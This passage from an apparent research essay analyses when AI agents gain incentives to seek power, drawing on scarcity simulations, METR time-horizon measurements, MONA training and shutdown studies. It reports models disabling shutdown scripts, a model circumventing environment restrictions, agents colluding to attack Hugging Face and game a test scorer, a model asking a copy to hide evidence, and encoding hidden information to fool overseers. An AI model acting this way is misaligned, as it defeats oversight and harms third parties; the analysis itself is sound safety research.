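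| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% | 34% |

Laws appeared to help only in the abundant lake, and that difference is no longer statistically significant after a correction for running several tests.

The smallest lake can support exactly four agents, since four times 7 is 28. Expelling one agent early enough could save the other four, so agents that cared only about their own survival should vote to expel somebody else. But across the three lakes, only 1.6 per cent of the laws that visibly named a victim passed in the standard runs, though such laws made up 17 per cent of proposals. In the smallest lake, even the agents that such a law would have spared voted for it only 18 per cent of the time.

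When Rehm gave the group a starting stock of 100 units, survival in the smallest lake rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Proposals to expel members almost disappeared, and ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five agents. This is fairly good evidence that the shortage prompted the proposals, because the agents had the same powers and only the supply had changed.

In the separate test, Rehm isolated the effect of wording by keeping the proposed law the same and varying how scarce the fish were, whom the law would expel and which short note, if any, followed the prompt. Without a note, agents became more willing to accept their own expulsion as fish became scarcer, the opposite of what a survival instinct would produce. In the smallest lake, a note about duty to the community raised this willingness to 91 per cent, while a note telling agents to follow their own interest lowered it to 2.5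 per cent. In the abundant lake, the same notes made a difference of at most 9 percentage points.

The note's description of the agents' motives largely determined whether an agent would give up its place when there wasn't enough for everyone, but it hardly mattered when there was.

The form of the ballot also affected how agents voted. In a second test, they approved an expulsion 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the victim, but 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would take effect only in a later round and the ballot showed nobody losing their place. Many voters mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so these voters had not overlooked it. Agents that seem unwilling to take power from one another may be much more willing when the victim is not yet known.

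Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite market simulations in which language models acting as sellers colluded or divided the market between them without being told to, presumably at the buyers' expense. In the same review, they note that language models behave differently in repeated games when the framing changes, even if the payoffs stay the same.

### Scarcity, chance and patience in the same experiment

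None of these experiments varied scarcity, randomness and the planning horizon separately.

| Experiment | Scarcity | Randomness | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and simonsdsuo | No consumable resource | Not varied | Varied |
| Leibo and colleagues | Varied | Not varied | Varied |
| Perolat and colleagues | Created by the agents | Not varied | Mostly fixed |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Not isolated | Not varied | Not varied |
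| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Varied | Not varied | Inferred from behaviour |
| Rehm | Varied | Not varied | Not varied |

The experiment by Leibo and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, but it uses the simplest agents. For language models, the evidence on planning horizons is indirect. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* mentions a 2025 experiment in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences used a shared resource more sustainably than short-sighted ones. But telling an agent to think ahead may improve its reasoning without changing how much it values later rewards.

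The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of randomness. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which uncertainty about the size of a shared resource led people to take more of it. Their own simulation is deterministic, so it can't show whether language models would do the same.

GovSim would be easy to adapt for such a test. Instead of always doubling, the remaining fish could multiply by 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability, which leaves the average growth unchanged as long as the lake stays below its limit. A random draw could also decide after each round whether the game continues, as in Dal Bó's experiments with people. Researchers could then separately vary the size of the lake, the spread of the growth rates and the chance of another round, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

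## How far ahead trained AI systems look

Researchers have hardly tested how much language models value the future when resources are scarce. Yet in the investment example, as in Carlsmith's condition for going rogue, an agent has a reason to acquire power only if it values results that come late enough for the power to help. It is hard to say whether today's AI systems value such results, partly because "long-horizon" can refer to at least five properties of a system.

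### Five meanings of "horizon"

| Quantity | Example | How to find it out |
|---|---|---|
| Training discount factor | No discounting within an answer | Read the training settings |
| Episode length | One coding session | Read the training settings |
| Task length | A job that takes a person 12 hours | Test the system on jobs that people have timed |
| Planning depth | A written plan of 20 steps | Read the system's reasoning |
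| Horizon of concern | Giving up reward now for a result next year | Offer costly choices between earlier and later results |

Suppose developers train an agent on hour-long coding sessions without discounting later rewards. It might learn to finish a job in that hour that would take a person two days. It might also plan only three commands ahead and value nothing that happens after the software passes its tests.

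In earlier sections, γ represented the horizon of concern. Task length and planning depth affect what an agent can do about its concerns, and the training settings affect which concerns it is likely to acquire.

### What happens when an episode ends

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. One complete attempt is an episode, which might be a single answer to a maths problem or a session with hundreds of commands. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective as the reward for the present action plus the expected rewards for all later actions in the episode, discounted by a factor γ.

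Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training often treats each token as a step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer would have a weight of 0.00004 at the first token, so the model would learn almost nothing about how to begin. Developers therefore often leave discounting out. Ouyang and colleagues applied none when they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, and the method DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025 gives every token in an answer the same credit for the final result.

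When γ is 1, rewards keep their full weight until the episode ends and have none afterwards. This doesn't make a model farsighted in the sense used in earlier sections. In a two-minute episode, for example, rewards from the third minute on have no weight, while an agent that acts once a second with γ = 0.999 and no cut-off gives a reward ten minutes away 55 per cent of its full weight.

Suppose an agent can open an account that will still exist in later sessions. Opening it reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 units in this session but would increase it by 0.1 in each of the next hundred. The net gain is almost 10 units, but training that counts only reward from the current session discourages opening the account. If the account also brought in 0.2 units before the session ended, training would encourage opening it.

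Episode length therefore matters more than γ. Rohin Shah, the senior researcher on *MONA*, said in a June 2026 interview that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most. He expected models to learn to pursue short-term reward instead of developing the long-term ambitions that would make power-seeking useful.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure with "horizon" in its name comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

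METR runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, for example, the model should succeed four times in five only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less.

This horizon measures task length. One of the main researchers behind it, in a list of its limitations published by METR (2026), describes it as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50 per cent success rate. It isn't the time a model spends working, because models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tests also don't require a model to give up anything now for a benefit after the task, so a model that cares only about the present task could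 get the highest possible score.

In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (95 per cent confidence interval about 3 to 12 hours). METR had measured how long humans take on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours.

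Results near the top of the range depend heavily on how METR treats the data. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June.

| Model | Treatment of the data | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours |
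| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts with cheating left out | 71 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours |

In the second row, better results on short tasks lower the horizon. Fewer unexpected failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, which lowers the estimated success rate on long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust, and since May 2026 it has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

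The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

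Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In its list of limitations, METR says they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Naam argues from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

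Longer tasks give a model more incentive to seek power, even if it has no goals beyond the task, because they leave more time to obtain and use a second machine, as in the earlier deadline example. An agent that can complete longer tasks is also more likely to succeed in obtaining the machine.

### How concern could outlast an episode

Training on short episodes doesn't guarantee that a model will care only about the short term. A coding agent might learn the goal of writing software that passes the tests in this session, or the goal of writing software that works for years. If nothing it does in one session affects the next, and the tests are good, both goals lead to much the same actions during training, so the rewards can't favour one over the other. The goals lead to different actions only when the agent can give something up now for a later benefit.

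If the agent's actions during training can affect later sessions, the rewards discourage it from investing in those sessions, as in the account example. But an agent that cared about the distant future and understood its situation could avoid investing during training and start afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that limiting which behavior is rewarded in training doesn't fully limit what a model does. For example, models trained to predict the next token write coherent paragraphs. If developers give a model a stable character, the model may also pursue aims that its reinforcement learning never directly encouraged.

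Persistent memory can lengthen the episode in practice. Suppose writing notes lowers an agent's reward by 0.1 in this session and raises it by 0.3 in the next. Training discourages note-taking if it scores each session separately, but encourages it if it scores the two together. Scoring a longer chain of sessions together could teach an agent to acquire accounts, contacts or money for later use.

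An instruction can also give an AI a distant goal directly. In Carlsmith's example, someone asks an AI to optimise a retirement portfolio, a task that concerns results decades away even if the training episodes were short. But he sees no strong argument that AI systems optimising over unlimited periods would be commercially useful.

One way to study how much weight language models give to future rewards is to ask about their preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) had models choose between money now and larger sums later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward delayed by time t has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

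The shape of the discount curve affects long-term incentives. With k = 0.1 per month, a reward one year away has a weight of 0.45, and a reward ten years away has a weight of 0.08. If an agent with a constant discount factor also gave the one-year reward a weight of 0.45, it would give the ten-year reward a weight of only 0.0004.

But people often discount hyperbolically too, and a model trained on their writing may be giving a typical human answer. It also doesn't receive the money. A more informative experiment would let an agent give up points early in a task to gain a tool, and vary when the tool became useful: during that task, in a later session or only after someone had replaced the agent.

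### Wrong goals or no stable goal

An agent that cares about the distant future also has to stick to its plans. Carlsmith lists this among the prerequisites for going rogue, because a plan to gain power is of little use to an agent that abandons it halfway. A constant risk of permanently dropping the plan shortens the effective horizon, just as the risk of being stopped does. At γ = 0.99, a risk of 1 per cent per step halves the horizon to about 50 steps.

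In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They divided a model's average error into bias, which comes from its typical result, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance.

Suppose a program has to pass two tests. One model always passes the first and always fails the second, while another passes each test half the time at random. Both fail half the tests on average. The first model makes the same error every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model's error-incoherence is 1/2, because bias and variance contribute equally to its error.

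The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the rise wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

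Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long series of steps towards it reliably.

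Hägele and colleagues conclude that AI failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This gives some reason to doubt that the models they tested could carry out long plans to gain power. But their measure compares results, which can vary even when an agent pursues a single goal. For example, a burglar with a fixed aim would show high variance if he tried a different window every night and succeeded at random.

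The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe the training goals for them were not seriously wrong. They worry that bias would dominate in more capable models if developers rewarded the wrong thing. Combining several answers to the same question reduced variance without affecting bias. Agents that act in the world often can't undo a step and try again, but better error correction could make them more coherent, whatever their goals.

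### Resisting shutdown during a short task

Some models have resisted shutdown during a short task, which should not happen if only farsighted agents have a reason to avoid it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. In some cases, models disabled the script in up to 97 per cent of attempts.

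A long horizon isn't necessary to explain this resistance. Suppose each answer is worth 1 to the model, two problems remain, and disabling the shutdown script takes one step that earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ, resisting is worth γ + γ², while allowing the shutdown is worth nothing. If there is no penalty for resisting, it is worthwhile at every discount factor above 0. With an immediate penalty of 0.5, it is worthwhile when γ is above about 0.37. Resisting gives the model only a small amount of power, the ability to keep operating, but the model can use it immediately.

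The models may also have misread which instruction took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind pointed out in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown. When the prompt stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stopped resisting. That would be unexpected if a drive for self-preservation had caused the resistance.

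Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sometimes resisted even when explicitly told not to interfere, so ambiguity may not explain every case. They also found that models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, which developers generally intend to outrank the user's message. This is consistent with the models ranking the instructions wrongly.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist it when the result would be an existential catastrophe. It adds that most results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

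Testers could look for longer-term goals by telling a model that it will be shut down after the last problem. A model whose only goal is to solve the problems would then have no reason to resist, but a model with later goals that depend on it still running would have one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes similar behaviour over much longer periods. It concerns an internal model designed to work on its own for a very long time. In one test, OpenAI told the model to share its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment and submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions.

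This, too, could be a mistake about which instruction took priority, combined with unusual persistence. The model needed a goal that lasted through the task, but didn't need to care about anything afterwards. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember improved this model's behavior. Some failures on long tasks may therefore come from forgetting a limit, which doesn't require a distant goal.

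OpenAI paused internal access, added monitoring that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, though this is OpenAI's account of its own model.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol mentions reports from OpenAI that the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These attempts are harder to interpret than other incidents because the model might have been protecting the result of its current task, or it might have been protecting itself from later correction. Only the second motive would require the model to care about what happens after the task.

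### Training on short-term reward

Farquhar and colleagues propose limiting the incentive during training. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), rewards each step separately, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer also rewards steps that seem likely to help later. The agent can then learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer understands and approves.

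In the earlier example, an immediate reward for standing in the hall made a short-sighted robot act like a patient one. MONA uses the same effect deliberately. MONA protects against power-seeking only if the overseer doesn't approve of acquiring power.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but simple tests that almost any program could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs.

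In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

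The third setting is closest to the investment example. An agent on a grid is supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If the agent first uses a block to obstruct the camera, it can push both blocks in and collect two rewards. Suppose each reward is 1, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and the intended route takes five steps while the camera-blocking route takes 20. The intended route is then worth 0.95 and the camera-blocking route 1.8. An agent that optimises over only the next eight steps has no reason to block the camera, because it doesn't count the second reward.

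In the experiment, a longer optimisation horizon made the agent more likely to block the camera but also tended to improve its performance. When the overseer's judgement was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. When the overseer's errors were moderate, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short to lead it to block the camera.

MONA fails if approval depends on what happens later. In the loan setting, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and based approval on the outcome. The agent again learned to hide information about the applicant's nationality in its summaries. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or misleading the overseer about a plan.

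MONA's main drawback is that agents won't learn good strategies that their overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go program, that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough, but see it as an option for much more capable ones. It is still unclear how much performance agents would lose on long tasks, since the language-model experiments had only two steps and the longer experiments used a simple grid environment.

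### Restricting long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. They argue that testing can't establish that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is safe. It might behave well because it recognises the test, and giving it a real opportunity to misbehave would be dangerous. They therefore recommend that governments prohibit developers from building such agents and control the resources needed to build them.

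Some of the same researchers have since proposed an alternative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Meanwhile, OpenAI's report shows that at least one leading developer has deliberately built a model to work alone for long periods.

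A regulator would have to decide which kind of horizon to restrict. The definition by Cohen and colleagues comes closest to the horizon of concern, meaning how far into the future a system's goals extend, but this is the hardest kind to observe. Episode length is easy to read from training records, but a limit on it would miss a model that trained on hour-long sessions and later received a five-year goal from a customer. A limit on the length of tasks a model can complete would cover that model if it were capable enough, but it would also cover many coding agents whose goals don't extend beyond the job.

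## Chance and rivalry where AI agents are deployed

How far ahead an agent plans depends largely on its training, but the chance and competition it faces depend on where it is deployed. The same model may repair software in one job and order office supplies in another. Those jobs involve different random events, and different parties compete with the agent for resources.

### What chance does in different jobs

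Extra options help an agent only if it learns the outcome of chance events before it has to choose. Otherwise, it gains more from a reserve or better control.

| Setting | What is random | When the agent finds out | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding sandbox | Failed downloads, restarts | Before its next step | Retries, backups |
| Open internet | Blocked pages, people's replies | Before the next page, but after sending a message | Extra accounts |
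| Purchasing | Suppliers' prices | Before it buys | More suppliers |
| Trading | Later price changes | After it has committed | Cash |
| Robot | Slips, people in the way | Often after it has moved | Battery charge, a better grip |

A coding sandbox is a closed environment where an agent writes and runs programs. Most results there are predictable, because the same program usually gives the same output for the same input. But suppose a download fails one time in ten. A second server that fails independently and just as often raises the chance of getting the file from 90 to 99 per cent. If the fault is temporary, retrying the first server works just as well. Extra access is useful here only when retrying is slow or impossible.

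An agent on the open internet can see when a site has blocked it and then try a second account. It can't see how a person will answer a message until it has sent it, and it can't take the message back. But if the person refuses, the agent can try again from another account.

A purchasing agent sees prices before it buys, so it can choose the lowest. If each supplier's price is an independent random number between 50 and 100, the lowest price averages 75 with one supplier, 66.7 with two and 54.5 with ten. An eleventh supplier lowers the average by only about 0.4. An agent that has to commit before it sees any quotes pays 75 on average, however many suppliers it has.

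A trading agent has to commit before it sees how prices move, so having more things to buy doesn't help unless it can predict prices. More cash can help by letting it keep trading after a loss. Suppose each trade gains 10 or loses 8 with equal probability, and the agent has to stop for good when it can't cover a loss of 8. If it starts with 8, it has an even chance of losing everything on the first trade, so its expected gain over two trades is 1.5. If it starts with 16, it can always make both trades, and its expected gain is 2. The extra 8 adds nothing if there is only one trade, and starting with more than 16 helps only if there are more than two.

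Chance often weakens a robot's control. If its grip fails one time in twenty whichever door it uses, a second door doesn't help. The robot would gain from a better gripper, or from keeping people out of the corridor if they sometimes bump into it. Extra battery charge helps up to a limit. If a job takes 40 or 60 minutes with equal probability, a 50-minute charge is enough half the time and a 60-minute charge is always enough, so any charge beyond 60 minutes is useless for this job.

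Within each job, chance gives the agent a reason to acquire particular things, usually in limited amounts. An agent that moved between all these jobs and cared about its overall success would have more reason to acquire money and accounts, because they help in several of the jobs.

### What deployed agents share

Agents that work for the same company can compete for computing power and access to outside services. Suppose ten agents share an account that accepts 100 requests per minute. Each has a long queue of work and sends 20 requests per minute, so the service accepts about 10 from each. If one agent starts sending 40, and the service accepts requests at random, it will accept about 18 from that agent and about 9 from each of the others. This works like the earlier lottery contest, with requests in place of spending. If extra requests are free and the agent cares only about its own queue,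 it has an incentive to send as many as it can.

Budgets of computing time are rival only if the agents draw on a common pool, not if each has its own allowance.

Evaluation scores can also be rival, meaning that one agent's success reduces another's chance of passing. This happens when only the top ten agents pass, but not when every correct answer passes. Some training methods score each attempt against the average of all attempts at the same task. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, a single success in four attempts scores 0.75 above the average, but if all four succeed, none scores above it. Such a method could reward sabotage if the attempts could affect one another, even though the designers only meant to compare them.

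*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures conflict in a group as the probability that two randomly chosen members have incompatible goals. Suppose ten purchasing agents work for two companies that both want the last empty warehouse. If five work for each company, 25 of the 45 possible pairs are opposed, or 56 per cent. If eight work for one company and two for the other, 16 pairs are opposed, or 36 per cent, and if all ten work for the same company, no pairs are opposed.

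The model scores each subject separately, so two sales agents can be opposed over a customer but agree about keeping prices high. It also multiplies the conflict by the geometric mean of the weights the two agents give to the subject, so the score is zero when one of them doesn't care about it. But an AI that doesn't care what happens to a farm may still take the farm's energy. To capture that conflict, the modeller would have to define the subject as who gets the energy instead of what happens to the farm. The score therefore describes conflicts that someone has already identified and doesn't show which shortages will create new ones.

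### When companies compete

Two airlines may compete for passengers while each uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails. If the agents' goal is to answer each email correctly, neither gains anything when the other airline loses a passenger, so the agents have no reason to compete with each other.

A company can change this by giving its agent a different objective, such as increasing market share. The agent then gains when a competitor loses customers, and it may benefit from information or access that weakens the competitor.

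Agents with competing objectives can also collude instead of fighting each other, as sellers did in the market simulations mentioned earlier. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutional AI* that in such cases each agent pursues its assigned goal, but the combined result isn't what the designers intended. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that testing agents one at a time can miss such behaviour.

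A small example shows why agents might do this. Two sellers offer an item that costs them 4 to ten buyers who will each pay up to 10. If both charge 10 and share the buyers equally, each earns 30 per round. If one charges 9, it takes all the buyers and earns 50, but if the other then cuts its price and both end up charging 5, each earns only 5 per round from then on. Keeping the price at 10 is at least as good as undercutting when γ is 0.44 or more. Patience prevents conflict between these agents, as it did between the two programs that shared a processor, but the buyers pay higher prices as a result.

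Competition can also affect agents through selection, without changing any agent's goal. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's sales agents mislead customers and sell 20 per cent more than the others as a result. In each round, the company copies its agents in proportion to their sales. After ten rounds, about 25 per cent of the agents mislead customers, and after twenty, about 67 per cent do. This can happen even if the agents don't know that competitors exist. The share grows because the company selects for sales without checking how the agents make them.

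A race between developers could have a similar effect through training. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, an October 2026 article relaying Fortune's reporting, describes an industry in which safety checks compete with launch deadlines. Developers run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to help monitor them. If an exercise has a loophole that nobody notices, training can reward the model for using it.

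The same article describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment in order to get the right answers. This supports the claim that badly checked training can lead to rule-breaking. It doesn't show that competition caused the bad checking, since a company without rivals could also be careless.

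### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to retrieve a piece of data from a program using a specified security flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

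METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal OpenAI model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators had AI analysts classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several reasons.

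| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't check these classifications closely. The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from what causes its behaviour. Still, the numbers fit METR's broader finding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them.

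The agents had different programs to attack, but information about the scorer, internet access and credentials would have helped nearly all of them. The attack resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted in that agents with different tasks sought the same means.

Rivalry explains little of it. One agent's pass didn't make another's less likely, and agents could share what they learned without losing the use of it. METR found that they shared freely. A small fraction kept to their own tasks, but METR noticed none trying to leave the general work to others. The agents sometimes got in each other's way. They developed rules about who could change shared files and systems but didn't always follow them, and one agent complained that someone had changed its files after it had told the others to wait. These were mostly coordination problems. METR found only a few explicit trades.

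The number of agents may have increased the incentive to attack, because one agent's discovery could help every other agent that heard about it. The lottery contest leaves this out and counts each newcomer only as a rival who reduces what the others can expect to win. Suppose an attempt to learn the scorer's rules takes effort worth 0.05, has a 1 per cent chance of success, and would bring a benefit of 1 to every agent that heard the result. An agent that cares only about its own task should not try, because its expected benefit is 0.01. If it cares equally about 699 others, the expected benefit is 7.

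Some agents put the group first by running experiments that might help it but were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer in a forbidden way. One reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". An agent whose position is worth nothing has nothing to lose by taking a risk, unlike the agent in the earlier gamble, which had a comfortable position and refused a risky bid for power. The agents' willingness to fail for the group is hard to explain as a drive to survive. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which might explain their concern for each other, but METR didn't investigate this.

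The agents faced a lot of uncertainty, mostly because they didn't know the scorer's rules, which were already fixed. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. They didn't rely on this method because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

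Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of such a check. A plain submission passes only if there is no check, while a disguised one passes half the time whether or not there is a check. If the agent can't find out which is the case, it should use the disguise, which gives it a 0.5 chance of passing. If it could find out first, it would submit plainly when there was no check, and its chance would rise by 0.1, to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the scorer instead decided at random after each submission whether to check, the agent could not find out in advance, so breaking into another company's computers to look for the rules would be pointless.

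Telling the agents the rules would have removed this reason for the attack, but it would not have prevented the cheating, because an agent that knew there was no check could have cheated immediately.

The agents also faced some real randomness, because the machines they ran on sometimes restarted without warning and erased recent work. Agents responded by saving copies of their notes where others could read them and by building systems to record the restarts. The earlier models would predict such reserves against random losses. Agents also tried to predict the restarts, often from very little evidence, and some tried to cause them, because they hoped a restart would replace the program they had to attack with an easier one. A quarter of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave resetting that program as a reason for joining the attack, so randomness was at most a secondary cause.

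The evidence on planning horizons is mixed. Many of the agents METR describes ran for days and followed plans with many steps, but their goal was usually to pass the current test. Some passed on their notes when their run was about to end, or left programs that would send information to the others afterward. An agent that cared only about its own run would have no reason to do this. But the agents that benefited were working at the same time, so caring about the next few days, rather than the distant future, would be enough to explain the behavior METR reports.

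### A test with no good way to fail

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" when explaining the attack.

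Financiarul reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how the test was graded. An agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. If a pass is worth 1 and both kinds of failure are worth 0, such an agent maximizes its expected grade by cheating whenever it has any chance of not being caught.

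A penalty for getting caught would change that. If the penalty is c and cheating succeeds with probability p, cheating is worthwhile only when p − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the chance of success has to be above one half. Giving an agent 0.3 for correctly reporting that its task is impossible would also help, because even without a penalty, cheating would then be worthwhile only if p were above 0.3. But graders often don't know which tasks are impossible, and an agent that gets credit for any such report has a reason to give up on tasks that are merely hard.

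This explanation assumes that the agents were trying to get high grades. A test grade has no effect on a model unless developers train on it, so earlier training must have taught the agents to pursue high scores. If it did, the attack can be explained without a scarce resource or a distant goal, because the agents had a task they couldn't do, a possible way around it, and enough time to look for it.

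In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly "prosaic". The objection has some force, because bad grading explains why the agents wanted to cheat but not why so little held them back. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it should continue. METR found one agent that refused to join on ethical grounds, a few that limited what they did, and between three and six that considered alerting a person but didn't.

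In Carlsmith's terms, the agents had weak inhibitions. An agent that doesn't mind attacking a third party loses only the effort of the attack, so even a small incentive can be enough. The prosaic explanation is probably right about the motive, but it gives little reassurance about what such agents would do if they had a different motive.

METR's investigation covered about a week and had no comparison group, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account. The investigation can't show how many agents would have joined if every task had been possible, or if each had encountered the same opportunity alone.

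### AISI's 122 test runs

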